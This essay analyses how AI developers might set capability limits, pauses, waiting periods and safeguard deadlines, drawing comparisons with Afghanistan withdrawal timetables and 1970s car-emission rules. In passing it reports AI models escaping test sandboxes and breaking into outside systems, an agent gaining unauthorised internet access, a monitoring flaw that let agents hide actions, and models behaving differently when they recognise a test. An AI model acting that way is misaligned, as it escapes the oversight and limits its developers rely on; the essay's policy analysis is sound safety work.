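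OpenAI's published scores are logarithms of perplexity. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7. In an essay for OpenAI, Pachocki places the first groundbreaking results in mathematics at a score of 0.76, which would be a perplexity of about 2.1.

There is some scientific support for using perplexity as the measure. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia et al., 2022) found that perplexity was a better predictor of models' behavior than their size or training compute. Perplexity also reflects gains from better methods, which a compute threshold misses.

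Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before going beyond it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI proposed two principles:

- There should be limits on how far AI surpasses people, even if its developers have aligned it perfectly, because people might still be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.
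- Developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, beginning with reliable monitoring, before they pass each capability threshold.

Neither document contains a numerical limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, noted that Pachocki also gave no starting date. A week later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found that Altman and Brockman had also not said who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

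The closest thing to a numerical threshold is Pachocki's forecast that further transformative abilities will appear when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what those abilities will be, and he concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which ones would emerge at the earlier scores. A limit of 0.70 would therefore make developers stop before the range where he expects new, unknown abilities, but it would not show that a model at 0.69 was dangerous or that one at 0.71 was safe.

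The meaning of each step also changes as models improve. No model can predict text perfectly, because people often could have written something else. The score therefore has a floor, a lowest possible value, which nobody knows. If the floor were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.76 to 0.70 would have covered 38 per cent of the remaining distance. If it were 0.30, the same improvement would cover only 13 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor.

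Comparing models from different companies is even harder because companies divide text into tokens differently. Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* points out that changing the vocabulary size alone can lower perplexity. Suppose two models predict a 400-byte passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 100 for each. The first divides the passage into 100 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 100/100 = 1. The second divides it into 125 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 100/125 = 0.8. On OpenAI's scale, that difference of 0.2 is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's latest models.

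A fairly simple solution is to adjust each score for the number of tokens, as *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* does. Zvi reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead. Both models in the example would then score 100/(400 × log 2) ≈ 0.36 bits per byte.

The choice of text is a harder problem to solve. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft could report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because it uses the same tokenizer and has permission to use OpenAI's test set. Most developers have neither the tokenizer nor the permission. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code was a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the text OpenAI had trained them on.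 A company that trains on little code could look less advanced than it is.

A binding limit would give companies a reason to exploit these gaps. Developers normally want good scores, but a company near the limit would benefit from a worse score. It could leave out training data that resembled the test, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and focus on teaching the model to reason. Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity alongside other tests would make these tactics harder. Zvi suggests starting with each company's own trend, since changes between its successive models are informative even if companies can't yet compare their scores with each other. He notes that Anthropic prefers tests of specific abilities but has not named a concrete alternative.

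OpenAI's plan also needs a second measurement, because once a model reaches the limit, someone has to decide whether people can monitor it well enough to continue. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Even with a perfect perplexity score, developers would know only when to stop, and would have to rely on a vaguer standard to decide when they could start again.

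### What errors do to a trigger

Even an accurate test can produce many false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose 10 per cent of models are past a threshold, and a test is right 90 per cent of the time for models on either side of it. Out of 1,000 models, the test correctly flags 90 of the 100 that are past the threshold. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 that are not, so half of its 180 alarms are false.

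A test can justify delaying a release even if half its alarms are false, as long as releasing a dangerous model would do much more harm than a delay. Suppose a delay does 10 units of harm and releasing a dangerous model does 100. After an alarm, the expected harm from going ahead is 0.5 × 100 = 50, compared with 10 from delaying, so the developer should delay.

As more models become dangerous, passing the test becomes weaker evidence that a model is safe, even if the test's accuracy stays the same. If half of all models are past the line, only 10 per cent of alarms are false, but 10 per cent of the models that pass are dangerous. The expected loss from releasing a model that passes is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, the same as the loss from delaying it, so a pass no longer gives the developer a good reason to proceed.

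| Models past the line | Testing | False alarms, as a share of alarms | Dangerous models, as a share of those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | One test | 50 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | A second test after every alarm | 10 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | One test | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

Requiring a second positive test sharply reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous models through, because a dangerous model now gets through if either test misses it. The figures in the table hold only if the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. In practice, both tests may share the same weakness. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

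### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

A developer can make a trigger unambiguous, even when the measurement is very uncertain, by deciding beforehand where the burden of proof lies. With the 24-hour threshold, the developer could promise to act unless the whole interval was below 24 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, whose interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, would then require safeguards. It would not require them if the developer had promised to act only when the whole interval was above 24 hours.

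OpenAI took the precautionary approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, as Reuters reported, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, and two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

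Waiting for a firm conclusion would have left Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days. OpenAI's later finding suggests that acting early was justified, although OpenAI made both judgments itself.

Precaution also gives developers a better incentive to test well. A company that must act only after someone proves a model is dangerous benefits from weak tests. If it must instead act until it can show that the model is below the threshold, good tests save it money. Anthropic followed the same logic when it introduced its level 3 safeguards.

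But "cannot rule out" needs its own limit, since nobody can rule out a danger completely. A developer could specify, for instance, that it will act unless an outside evaluator puts the probability below 5 per cent. If abilities keep getting harder to measure, though, most new models will set off the rule, including many harmless ones. The safeguards then have to be practical enough to use routinely, or the company will come under pressure to loosen the rule.

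### Can companies share the same thresholds?

Developers have so far defined their thresholds differently. In July, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared their rules for cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much harm the model would add, so a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks after rewriting its framework in February.

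Anterola and colleagues propose translating such rules into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and must get through three stages, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5 per cent. If each success causes $2 million in damage, the expected annual harm is 1,000 × 0.05 × $2 million = $100 million. A new model then raises the chance at the second stage to 0.64, which raises the overall chance to 8 per cent, and attempts rise to 1,500. Expected annual harm is now $240 million, so the model has added $140 million.

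The added harm also depends on how a company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor that is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access and possibly higher if anyone can download the weights. If restricted access has a factor of 0.25, the added harm in the example falls to $35 million. Two companies with equally capable models could then face different requirements because they release them differently, and an auditor can examine that difference.

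The method makes assumptions visible but does not ensure that they are accurate. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose their own illustrative values for the chances of success, the number of attacks and the effect of restricted access. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. Their results are more useful for identifying where two companies disagree than for deciding whether one must stop.

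They are more optimistic about AI research, where they propose that evaluators measure progress, establish the normal trend and check whether a new model breaks it, without having to estimate the harm. They believe this could cover the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR has since done something similar at Anthropic, and its range of 1.3 to 3 shows how much room for disagreement would remain.

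The specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and that allowed for uncertainty. They also worried that conflicts of interest could lead companies to underestimate risks, and most wanted companies to disclose publicly when they crossed a threshold. The survey did not ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea, but some respondents volunteered doubts because the methods were so immature. A shared threshold for AI research would at least require comparable data from every company, including scores for unreleased models. METR obtained those scores from Anthropic because the company invited it in.

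## Can a calendar keep up with AI progress whose speed is uncertain?

A developer that promises a safeguard by a certain date has to guess how capable its models will be by then. Recent estimates of the speed of progress differ by more than a factor of two, and within a year that becomes a much larger difference in what the models can do.

### How a deadline goes stale

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so it could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Imagine that a developer with such a model promises a safeguard in 12 months. It thinks its models will need the safeguard once their horizon reaches 96 hours, and it expects that to take a year. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its length in hours after t days is:

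H = 12 × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the doubling time in days. Going from 12 hours to 96 takes three doublings, so the developer assumes each one takes four months.

That assumption has good support. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, in which models must succeed 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic wrote in June that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January, gave two other doubling times, 89 days for the period since 2024 and 196.5 days for the whole record since 2019.

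| Doubling time | Horizon after 3 months | Horizon after 12 months | Time to reach 96 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 24 hours | 206 hours | 267 days |
| 4 months (Anthropic; close to the UK institute's figure) | 20 hours | 96 hours | 365 days |
| 196.5 days (METR, since 2019) | 17 hours | 43 hours | 590 days |

At the fastest rate of progress, the safeguard arrives 98 days after it is first needed, when models can already handle tasks that would take a person five working weeks. At the slowest rate, it arrives 225 days early, and models can handle about one week's work at the deadline.

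These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, since progress could speed up or slow down. The developer would also have trouble telling which row of the table applied, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the horizon would pass 16 hours within 12 weeks at any of the three rates.

Uncertainty grows the further ahead a deadline is set. The highest projection is about 1.5 times the lowest after three months, 4.7 times after a year, and 22 times after two years. A developer can therefore base a deadline for next quarter on its present models, but a deadline two years away is little more than a guess about what the developer will need.

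In its Roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to finish most of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, 255 days later. In that time, the horizon would grow about 2.5-fold at the slowest of the three rates and 7.3-fold at the fastest. Security that is adequate after the slowest growth may be far too weak after the fastest.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period does not require a forecast of how fast AI will progress, because it begins when a model is ready. If the next model is ready six months early, the wait begins six months early too.

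Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to each model that advances the frontier, and only to research on making future models more capable, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" and let a qualified agency extend it substantially. Both versions allow developers to use the new model for safety work, according to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI. It also reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and admits that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require.

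Amodei sees a waiting period as a principled way to draw a line within recursive self-improvement, which covers a wide range of activities. At one end, Anthropic has used AI models for years to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on its chips more efficient. At the other, a model might build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks this may become possible soon and that no company should do it. According to The Straits Times, he argues that even a short waiting period prevents a new model from going straight to work on the next generation.

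The table compares each wait with a doubling time of four months. The last column assumes that each generation needs help from the one before it.

| Wait | Share of a 4-month doubling time | Growth in time horizon during the wait, on trend | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 per cent | 8 per cent | 26 |
| 60 days | 49 per cent | 41 per cent | 6 |
| 90 days | 74 per cent | 67 per cent | 4 |

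At today's pace, a 14-day wait is a small fraction of the time models take to double their horizon. But a wait matters more as progress speeds up. If an AI system could build its successor in a day, a 60-day wait would still limit it to about six generations a year. The wait would not limit how much each generation improved on the last, and a developer might avoid it by splitting one large advance into steps too small to count as "significantly" greater.

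A wait also delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the older model. If the new model would make their research 20 per cent faster, the work they do during a 14-day wait would have taken 14/1.2 ≈ 11.7 days with the new model, so they lose only 2.3 days. In a 90-day wait they lose 15 days. If the new model would double their speed, the losses rise to 7 and 45 days.

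Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about the risks of AI, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world, and that no progress happens during the waits. The waits would then postpone the disaster by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls these assumptions optimistic, and the example above suggests he is right about the second. With a 20 per cent gain in speed from each model, six waits would postpone the disaster by only 14 days.

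Amodei's proposal for the law would gain 360 to 540 days by Häggström's method. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do, and that Anthropic could simply give up the project. His conclusion follows easily if disaster is as likely as he thinks. A reader who thinks the risk is lower, or that a less careful company would take Anthropic's place, has more reason to consider the downsides of a delay.

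Amodei had addressed the general point in his essay two days before Häggström wrote. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he also notes that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. If each 90-day wait set Anthropic back 15 days, six waits would set it back 90 days, which could be most of its lead. A legally required wait for all American developers would keep Anthropic from losing ground to the others, but not to Chinese companies.

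Zvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make the worry about China manageable. He also questions Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. He finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it can, or how Amodei would find out if he were wrong. The promise has no date and no stated test, so nobody outside the company can tell what would require Anthropic to stop. Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. A longer wait would not answer these objections, which concern the decision to slow down instead of stopping.

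The exemption for safety work has a more practical problem. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. The two overlap, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful to researchers. The exemption still makes sense, because a ban on all use would keep the company from studying the new model during the time set aside for studying it. But the 14-day restriction won't be exact in practice until someone outside Anthropic can check what the model did during that period.

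### Pauses that end on a date or a condition

A developer that pauses its work must decide when to resume. It can set a date, or it can resume only once a stated condition is met. OpenAI and Anthropic tried several arrangements in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It used the pause to make its research systems more secure and to monitor more of its work. The post describes the pause in the past tense, so two weeks may be how long the work happened to take. OpenAI had not publicly promised to resume on a certain day.

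OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until smaller experiments gave more evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the run restarted on 28 August, after the company introduced new safety and security requirements, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The incident therefore affected the company for more than two weeks. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work together delayed the release of Astra by "a certain number of weeks".

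Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause at the time. It said its safeguards prevented the misaligned behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By November it was delaying its own next model to meet a higher safety standard. The two positions are compatible, but they show how much a condition depends on the standard a company applies, which the company can raise or lower.

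OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company announced the pause five days later. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

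This pause had no set end date but was shorter than the summer one. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its defenses. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. If it had promised to restart after seven days, it might have resumed with some of them still unfixed. Even a two-week pause would have been too short if the repairs had taken 40 days.

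OpenAI's condition was weak because only OpenAI could judge whether it was confident enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after the event, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

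Anthropic has delayed pretraining from November to January, a minimum of six weeks, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by then. The minimum prevents the company from declaring itself satisfied after a few days. Parekh reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse, but set no minimum length for that pause.

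| Pause in 2026 | Length | What had to happen before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Stronger research security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
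| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 or later | Anthropic's satisfaction with safety and security |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | No stated length | Better classifiers for misuse |

The blog Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, but objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that nobody will be able to check when pretraining begins. On 26 October, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Investors therefore had somewhat better assurance about this delay than the public had about most of the others, though they still couldn't judge whether the safety work was good enough.

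Both companies could make their conditions easier to check without choosing an end date. OpenAI could have published the tests its systems had to pass before training resumed and asked METR to confirm the results. It could also have promised a public update every two weeks during the pause and a notice within a day of its end.

### Which uses of a calendar still work

Regular reporting works at any speed of progress, provided the interval is short enough. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. At the fastest rate in the first table, a model's time horizon would double in about three months and quadruple in six, so a report could be badly out of date before the next one appeared. At the slowest rate, it would not quite double in six months. Reports every three months would suit the faster rates better but leave staff less time for each one, which is why Anthropic gave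 up quarterly testing in 2024. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding a significantly greater risk, which partly makes up for the longer interval.

A start date for work on a safeguard is also useful when the speed of progress is uncertain. If the safeguard takes nine months to build and the developer begins today, it will be ready about a week after models reach the 96-hour horizon at the fastest rate, and over ten months before they do at the slowest. Starting early may waste money, but the developer can slow the work down later if progress slows, and it has no similar remedy for starting late. A start date is easier to keep than a completion date, since managers can assign staff and money on the promised day even if nobody knows how long the research will take.

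Time limits on decisions work for a different reason. They require no forecast of what models will be able to do, and they can make caution the default when time runs out. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring system finds signs of dangerous behavior. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert was false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A pause that ends automatically on a date has the opposite default, because the developer can resume simply by waiting.

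A minimum wait belongs with these uses as long as the developer waits until it ends to decide whether to go ahead. Fourteen days may be enough to find an obvious flaw but too short to understand a subtle one. In such a case, the agency in Amodei's proposal could extend the legal wait, but nobody outside Anthropic can extend the company's 14-day wait.

Deadlines for finishing a safeguard work worst when the speed of progress is uncertain, because they protect people only if the danger arrives roughly when the developer expected. They can still help managers plan and let outsiders see when a project has slipped, but they need to be paired with a trigger tied to an event in case progress speeds up. For example, Altman said in Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* that OpenAI now prepares a safety case before certain reinforcement learning runs that it expects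 to make a model significantly more capable. If OpenAI starts such a run three months early, it has to prepare the safety case earlier too.

Anthropic could do the same with its security goal by promising to make the improvements by 1 July 2027 or before it trains a model above a stated level of ability, whichever comes first. Faster progress would then bring the deadline forward. Anthropic would still have to define that level in terms its tests could measure.

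## Why does a timetable work differently in a war than in technical progress?

A developer that sets a deadline may misjudge how fast AI will progress, but publishing the date does not change the technical problem. In a war, the enemy can read the timetable and plan around it, so even a deadline based on a perfect forecast may do harm.

Governments announce withdrawal dates anyway. The Atlantic Council's *Withdrawal Deadlines in War* (2020) finds that policymakers like to promise short, easy operations, often with a precise deadline. The American war in Afghanistan is a useful case because three presidents tried different combinations of dates and conditions against the same opponent.

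### Dates and conditions in Afghanistan

In *Remarks at the United States Military Academy at West Point, New York*, Obama (2009) announced that he would send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan and begin to bring American forces home after 18 months, in July 2011. He wanted to weaken the Taliban, the Islamist movement fighting the Afghan government, and to train Afghan forces to take over. He set no date for completing the withdrawal and promised to take "conditions on the ground" into account.

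Most news reports focused on the July 2011 date and overlooked the conditions, as the journalist Peter Bergen later wrote. When Obama spoke, the Afghan army and police controlled only one of the country's 34 provinces. *The Way Forward in Afghanistan* (White House, 2011) summarizes the fuller timetable he set out in June 2011. Ten thousand troops would leave that year, and all 33,000 troops he had added would be gone by the summer of 2012.

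In *Address to the Nation on United States Strategy in Afghanistan*, Trump (2017) rejected "arbitrary timetables" in favor of conditions. He said he would no longer announce troop numbers or the dates of operations, because America's enemies must never "believe they can wait us out". He blamed the American withdrawal from Iraq in 2011 for letting ISIS spread. His conditions were broad aims, such as preventing the Taliban from taking over Afghanistan, and he gave no test for when Afghan forces could achieve them alone.

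Thirty months later, his administration accepted a date. On 29 February 2020, it signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, to withdraw all US troops and contractors within 14 months. Craft (2020) sent the text to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative*. The United States would cut its forces to 8,600 in the first 135 days, from about 13,000 according to Associated Press' *Read the full U.S.-Taliban peace deal* (2020). The rest would leave in the following nine and a half months if the Taliban kept its side of the agreement.

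The Taliban's main obligation was to stop al-Qaeda and other groups from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. A ceasefire was only an agenda item for later talks with other Afghans. The published text did not require the Taliban to stop attacking the Afghan army in the meantime, so the conditions did not cover the danger that mattered most to the Afghan government.

In *Remarks on United States Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021), Biden kept the plan to leave but moved the deadline from 1 May to 11 September 2021 and dropped the conditions. He asked which conditions the United States would have to meet before leaving, how long that would take and what it would cost, and said he had heard no good answers. The day before, a senior official had told reporters that a conditions-based approach was "a recipe for staying in Afghanistan forever" (White House, *Background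 Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Afghanistan*, 2021).

In July 2021, Biden brought the end of the US military mission in Afghanistan forward to 31 August (Biden, 2021, *Remarks on United States Military Operations in Afghanistan and an Exchange*). The Taliban reached Kabul on 15 August.

### Waiting for an army to leave

A simple game with invented numbers shows what Trump feared. Suppose an insurgent group loses 1 for every month it keeps fighting and gains 20 if it is still fighting when the foreign army leaves. If it settles now, its payoff is 0. When the army announces that it will leave in 18 months, the payoff from holding out is 20 − 18 = 2, so the group fights on.

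Suppose the army names no date, and the group thinks there is a 3 per cent chance each month that the army will leave. The expected wait is 1/0.03 ≈ 33 months, so holding out is worth 20 − 33 = −13 and the group settles. Waiting one more month and then reconsidering would not help, because the group loses 1 by waiting and its expected gain is only 0.03 × 20 = 0.6.

| What the group expects (illustrative) | Expected wait | Value of holding out | Choice |
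|---|---|---|---|
| Exit in 18 months | 18 months | 2 | Fight on |
| Exit in 36 months | 36 months | −16 | Settle |
| No date, 3 per cent chance of exit each month | 33 months | −13 | Settle |
| No date, 6 per cent chance of exit each month | 17 months | 3 | Fight on |

A distant date discourages the group about as much as no date. Keeping the date secret also fails to discourage the group if it expects the army to leave soon. With these numbers, the group keeps fighting whenever it thinks the army has more than a 5 per cent chance of leaving each month.

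Another disadvantage of a known date is that the group has more reason to keep fighting as the date gets closer. After 12 of the 18 months, it has to fight for only 6 more to win a prize worth 20 months of fighting.

The Taliban did not give up when Trump stopped announcing withdrawal dates. According to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, a US government watchdog, the United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019, the most since at least 2009, and senior Afghan officials said their forces were recapturing territory. The Taliban still held out for a complete American withdrawal, and the United States agreed to one at Doha.

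The game suggests two explanations. The Taliban may have thought the Americans would soon tire of the war, a belief Trump encouraged by saying that his first instinct had been to pull out. Or the Taliban may have valued victory far more than the group in the example does. If the prize were 60, waiting 33 months for it would still leave a net gain of 27.

Statistical evidence suggests that insurgents in Afghanistan planned around the exit of foreign troops. In *Security Transitions*, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2021) studied the earlier handover from foreign to Afghan forces. Insurgent violence fell sharply when Afghan forces took over security, then surged when the foreign troops physically left. The researchers argue that the insurgents held back to make it easier for the troops to go. They infer this motive from the timing of the violence, but it explains both the fall and the surge.

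Insurgents can use the same tactic against a foreign army that ties its departure to a condition instead of a date, because they can influence the condition. If the army will go home once violence falls, they can reduce the violence until it has gone.

After the Doha agreement, the Taliban was patient only with the Americans. It began an offensive against Afghan forces within a few months, and its attacks on them peaked between September and November 2020. In March 2021 it threatened to resume attacks on American troops if they stayed beyond 1 May.

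### What dates did to the Afghan government

Obama answered the objection to dates in his 2009 speech. He argued that without a timeframe, the United States would lack "any sense of urgency in working with the Afghan Government". The waiting game supports him on this point. Although a date encourages the enemy, it also puts pressure on the ally, because a government that expects another 33 months of protection can put off reforms that it would have to start at once if it had only 18.

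Until Biden announced the US withdrawal in April 2021, President Ashraf Ghani's inner circle had not realized that Afghan forces could not supply themselves, according to VOA. The date worked in the sense that it made Afghan leaders notice a serious weakness, but it came too late, leaving them only four months. WLRN (2022) reports that they had dismissed an earlier warning that the Americans were leaving.

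The Doha agreement should have given the Afghans 14 months' notice of the American withdrawal. But the United States had excluded the Afghan government from the talks, and Afghan officials struggled to understand the deal. They may also have doubted American dates because Obama had postponed a planned withdrawal in 2015, after the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz.

A deadline can make an ally work faster, but fourteen months would not have been enough for everything in any case. Afghanistan's air force was its greatest advantage over the Taliban, and nobody expected it to sustain itself before 2030, about nine years after the deadline.

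SIGAR's interim report, *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), called the U.S. decision to leave Afghanistan the single most important factor in the collapse. The 2023 report still listed the decision first among six short-term causes, but no longer called it the most important. It added that the failure to build independent forces had created the conditions for the collapse long before. The Defense and State Departments had denied SIGAR access to their staff, and the Defense Department disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions.

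Neither report can fully separate the effect of announcing a date from the effect of leaving. The United States cut its airstrikes after Doha, and in May 2021 it withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft. Afghan forces would have lost this support even if the Americans had left without warning. The announcement probably did the most harm to morale. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, told SIGAR that after Doha the average soldier went into "survival mode" and became open to offers from the other side.

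SIGAR also found that politically driven timetables had weakened the Afghan forces for years. In 2005, only 3,900 of Afghanistan's 34,000 "trained" police officers had taken the basic eight-week course. The others had attended a two-week course. In 2007, the army's basic training fell from 14 weeks to 10.

The 2009 surge had a timetable, which gave American trainers a reason to cover for the Afghans' weaknesses. They had to improve security quickly, so they provided air support, transport and medical evacuation themselves, and the Afghans came to depend on them. Defense One (2018) reported SIGAR's finding that aggressive timelines had also made civilian agencies spend "far too much money, far too quickly".

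A strategy based on conditions would have needed a reliable way to tell whether Afghan forces were ready, and the United States never had one. During the surge, the Defense Department changed its assessment methods five times. The best rating any unit received during the handover was "independent with advisors", although the aim was for Afghan forces to manage without advisers. Biden's questions about conditions were therefore fair, even though the withdrawal date he set turned out badly.

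### A deadline for cleaner cars

Technical work has no opponent trying to outlast the people doing it. A chemical reaction works the same way whether the law gives engineers five years to master it or fifty. The main danger is that the people who set the date have misjudged how long the work will take.

In 1970 the US Congress set car makers a deadline without knowing whether they could meet it. The Clean Air Act required them to cut emissions from new cars by 90 per cent by 1975. *Milestones*, a timeline from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the limits for that year as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. A limit of 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides would follow in 1976.

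Tom Cackette, who spent years writing car emissions rules for California, told the motoring publication Hagerty that power plants could comply with their rules using equipment already for sale, but car makers had to invent something better if existing technology couldn't meet the standard. Regulators call rules that require this kind of invention technology-forcing.

The car industry predicted that the 1970 Clean Air Act would be disastrous. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, an advocacy group's collection of industry warnings, quotes a trade association telling the Senate that manufacturers would have to shut down. Lee Iacocca of Ford called the bill "a threat to the entire American economy". General Motors warned that fitting catalytic converters, which turn harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones, to all its 1975 models could conceivably stop its entire production.

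EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (1973) records that five manufacturers, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, asked the agency to suspend the 1975 limits. In April 1973, William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, gave them another year. But he let California introduce stricter rules than the rest of the country, starting with the 1975 models. According to the website Resilience, he wanted to maintain momentum towards catalytic converters while limiting the risks of introducing a new technology nationwide.

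More extensions followed. By March 1975 his successor was deciding whether to suspend the limits for 1977 models as well, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975). In 1977 Congress postponed the full hydrocarbon limit to the 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to the 1981 models, and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides.

The full limits therefore took effect five or six years late. Even so, General Motors and other manufacturers began fitting catalytic converters to their 1975 models, and the device is now standard around the world. The EPA says its standards "directly sparked" the converter's development and use. The agency is praising its own work, and companies outside the car industry, mainly catalyst makers, developed much of the core technology. But those companies had far more reason to invest once they could expect the law to create a market.

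Congress got its forecast wrong, but the deadline still sped up the work. Missing the date meant several more years of dirtier air than planned, which did real harm but didn't end the effort. If a safeguard for a dangerous AI model is late, however, the model could do harm that nobody can reverse.

### Waiting for an extension

The car makers did react to the deadline. They knew more than the EPA about what their engineers could do, and they stood to gain by sounding pessimistic, so the agency could not easily tell an honest warning from a tactical one. The agency would also hardly dare to impose its penalty, because banning the sale of most new cars would have hurt the whole country. So if every manufacturer missed the deadline, each could expect more time.

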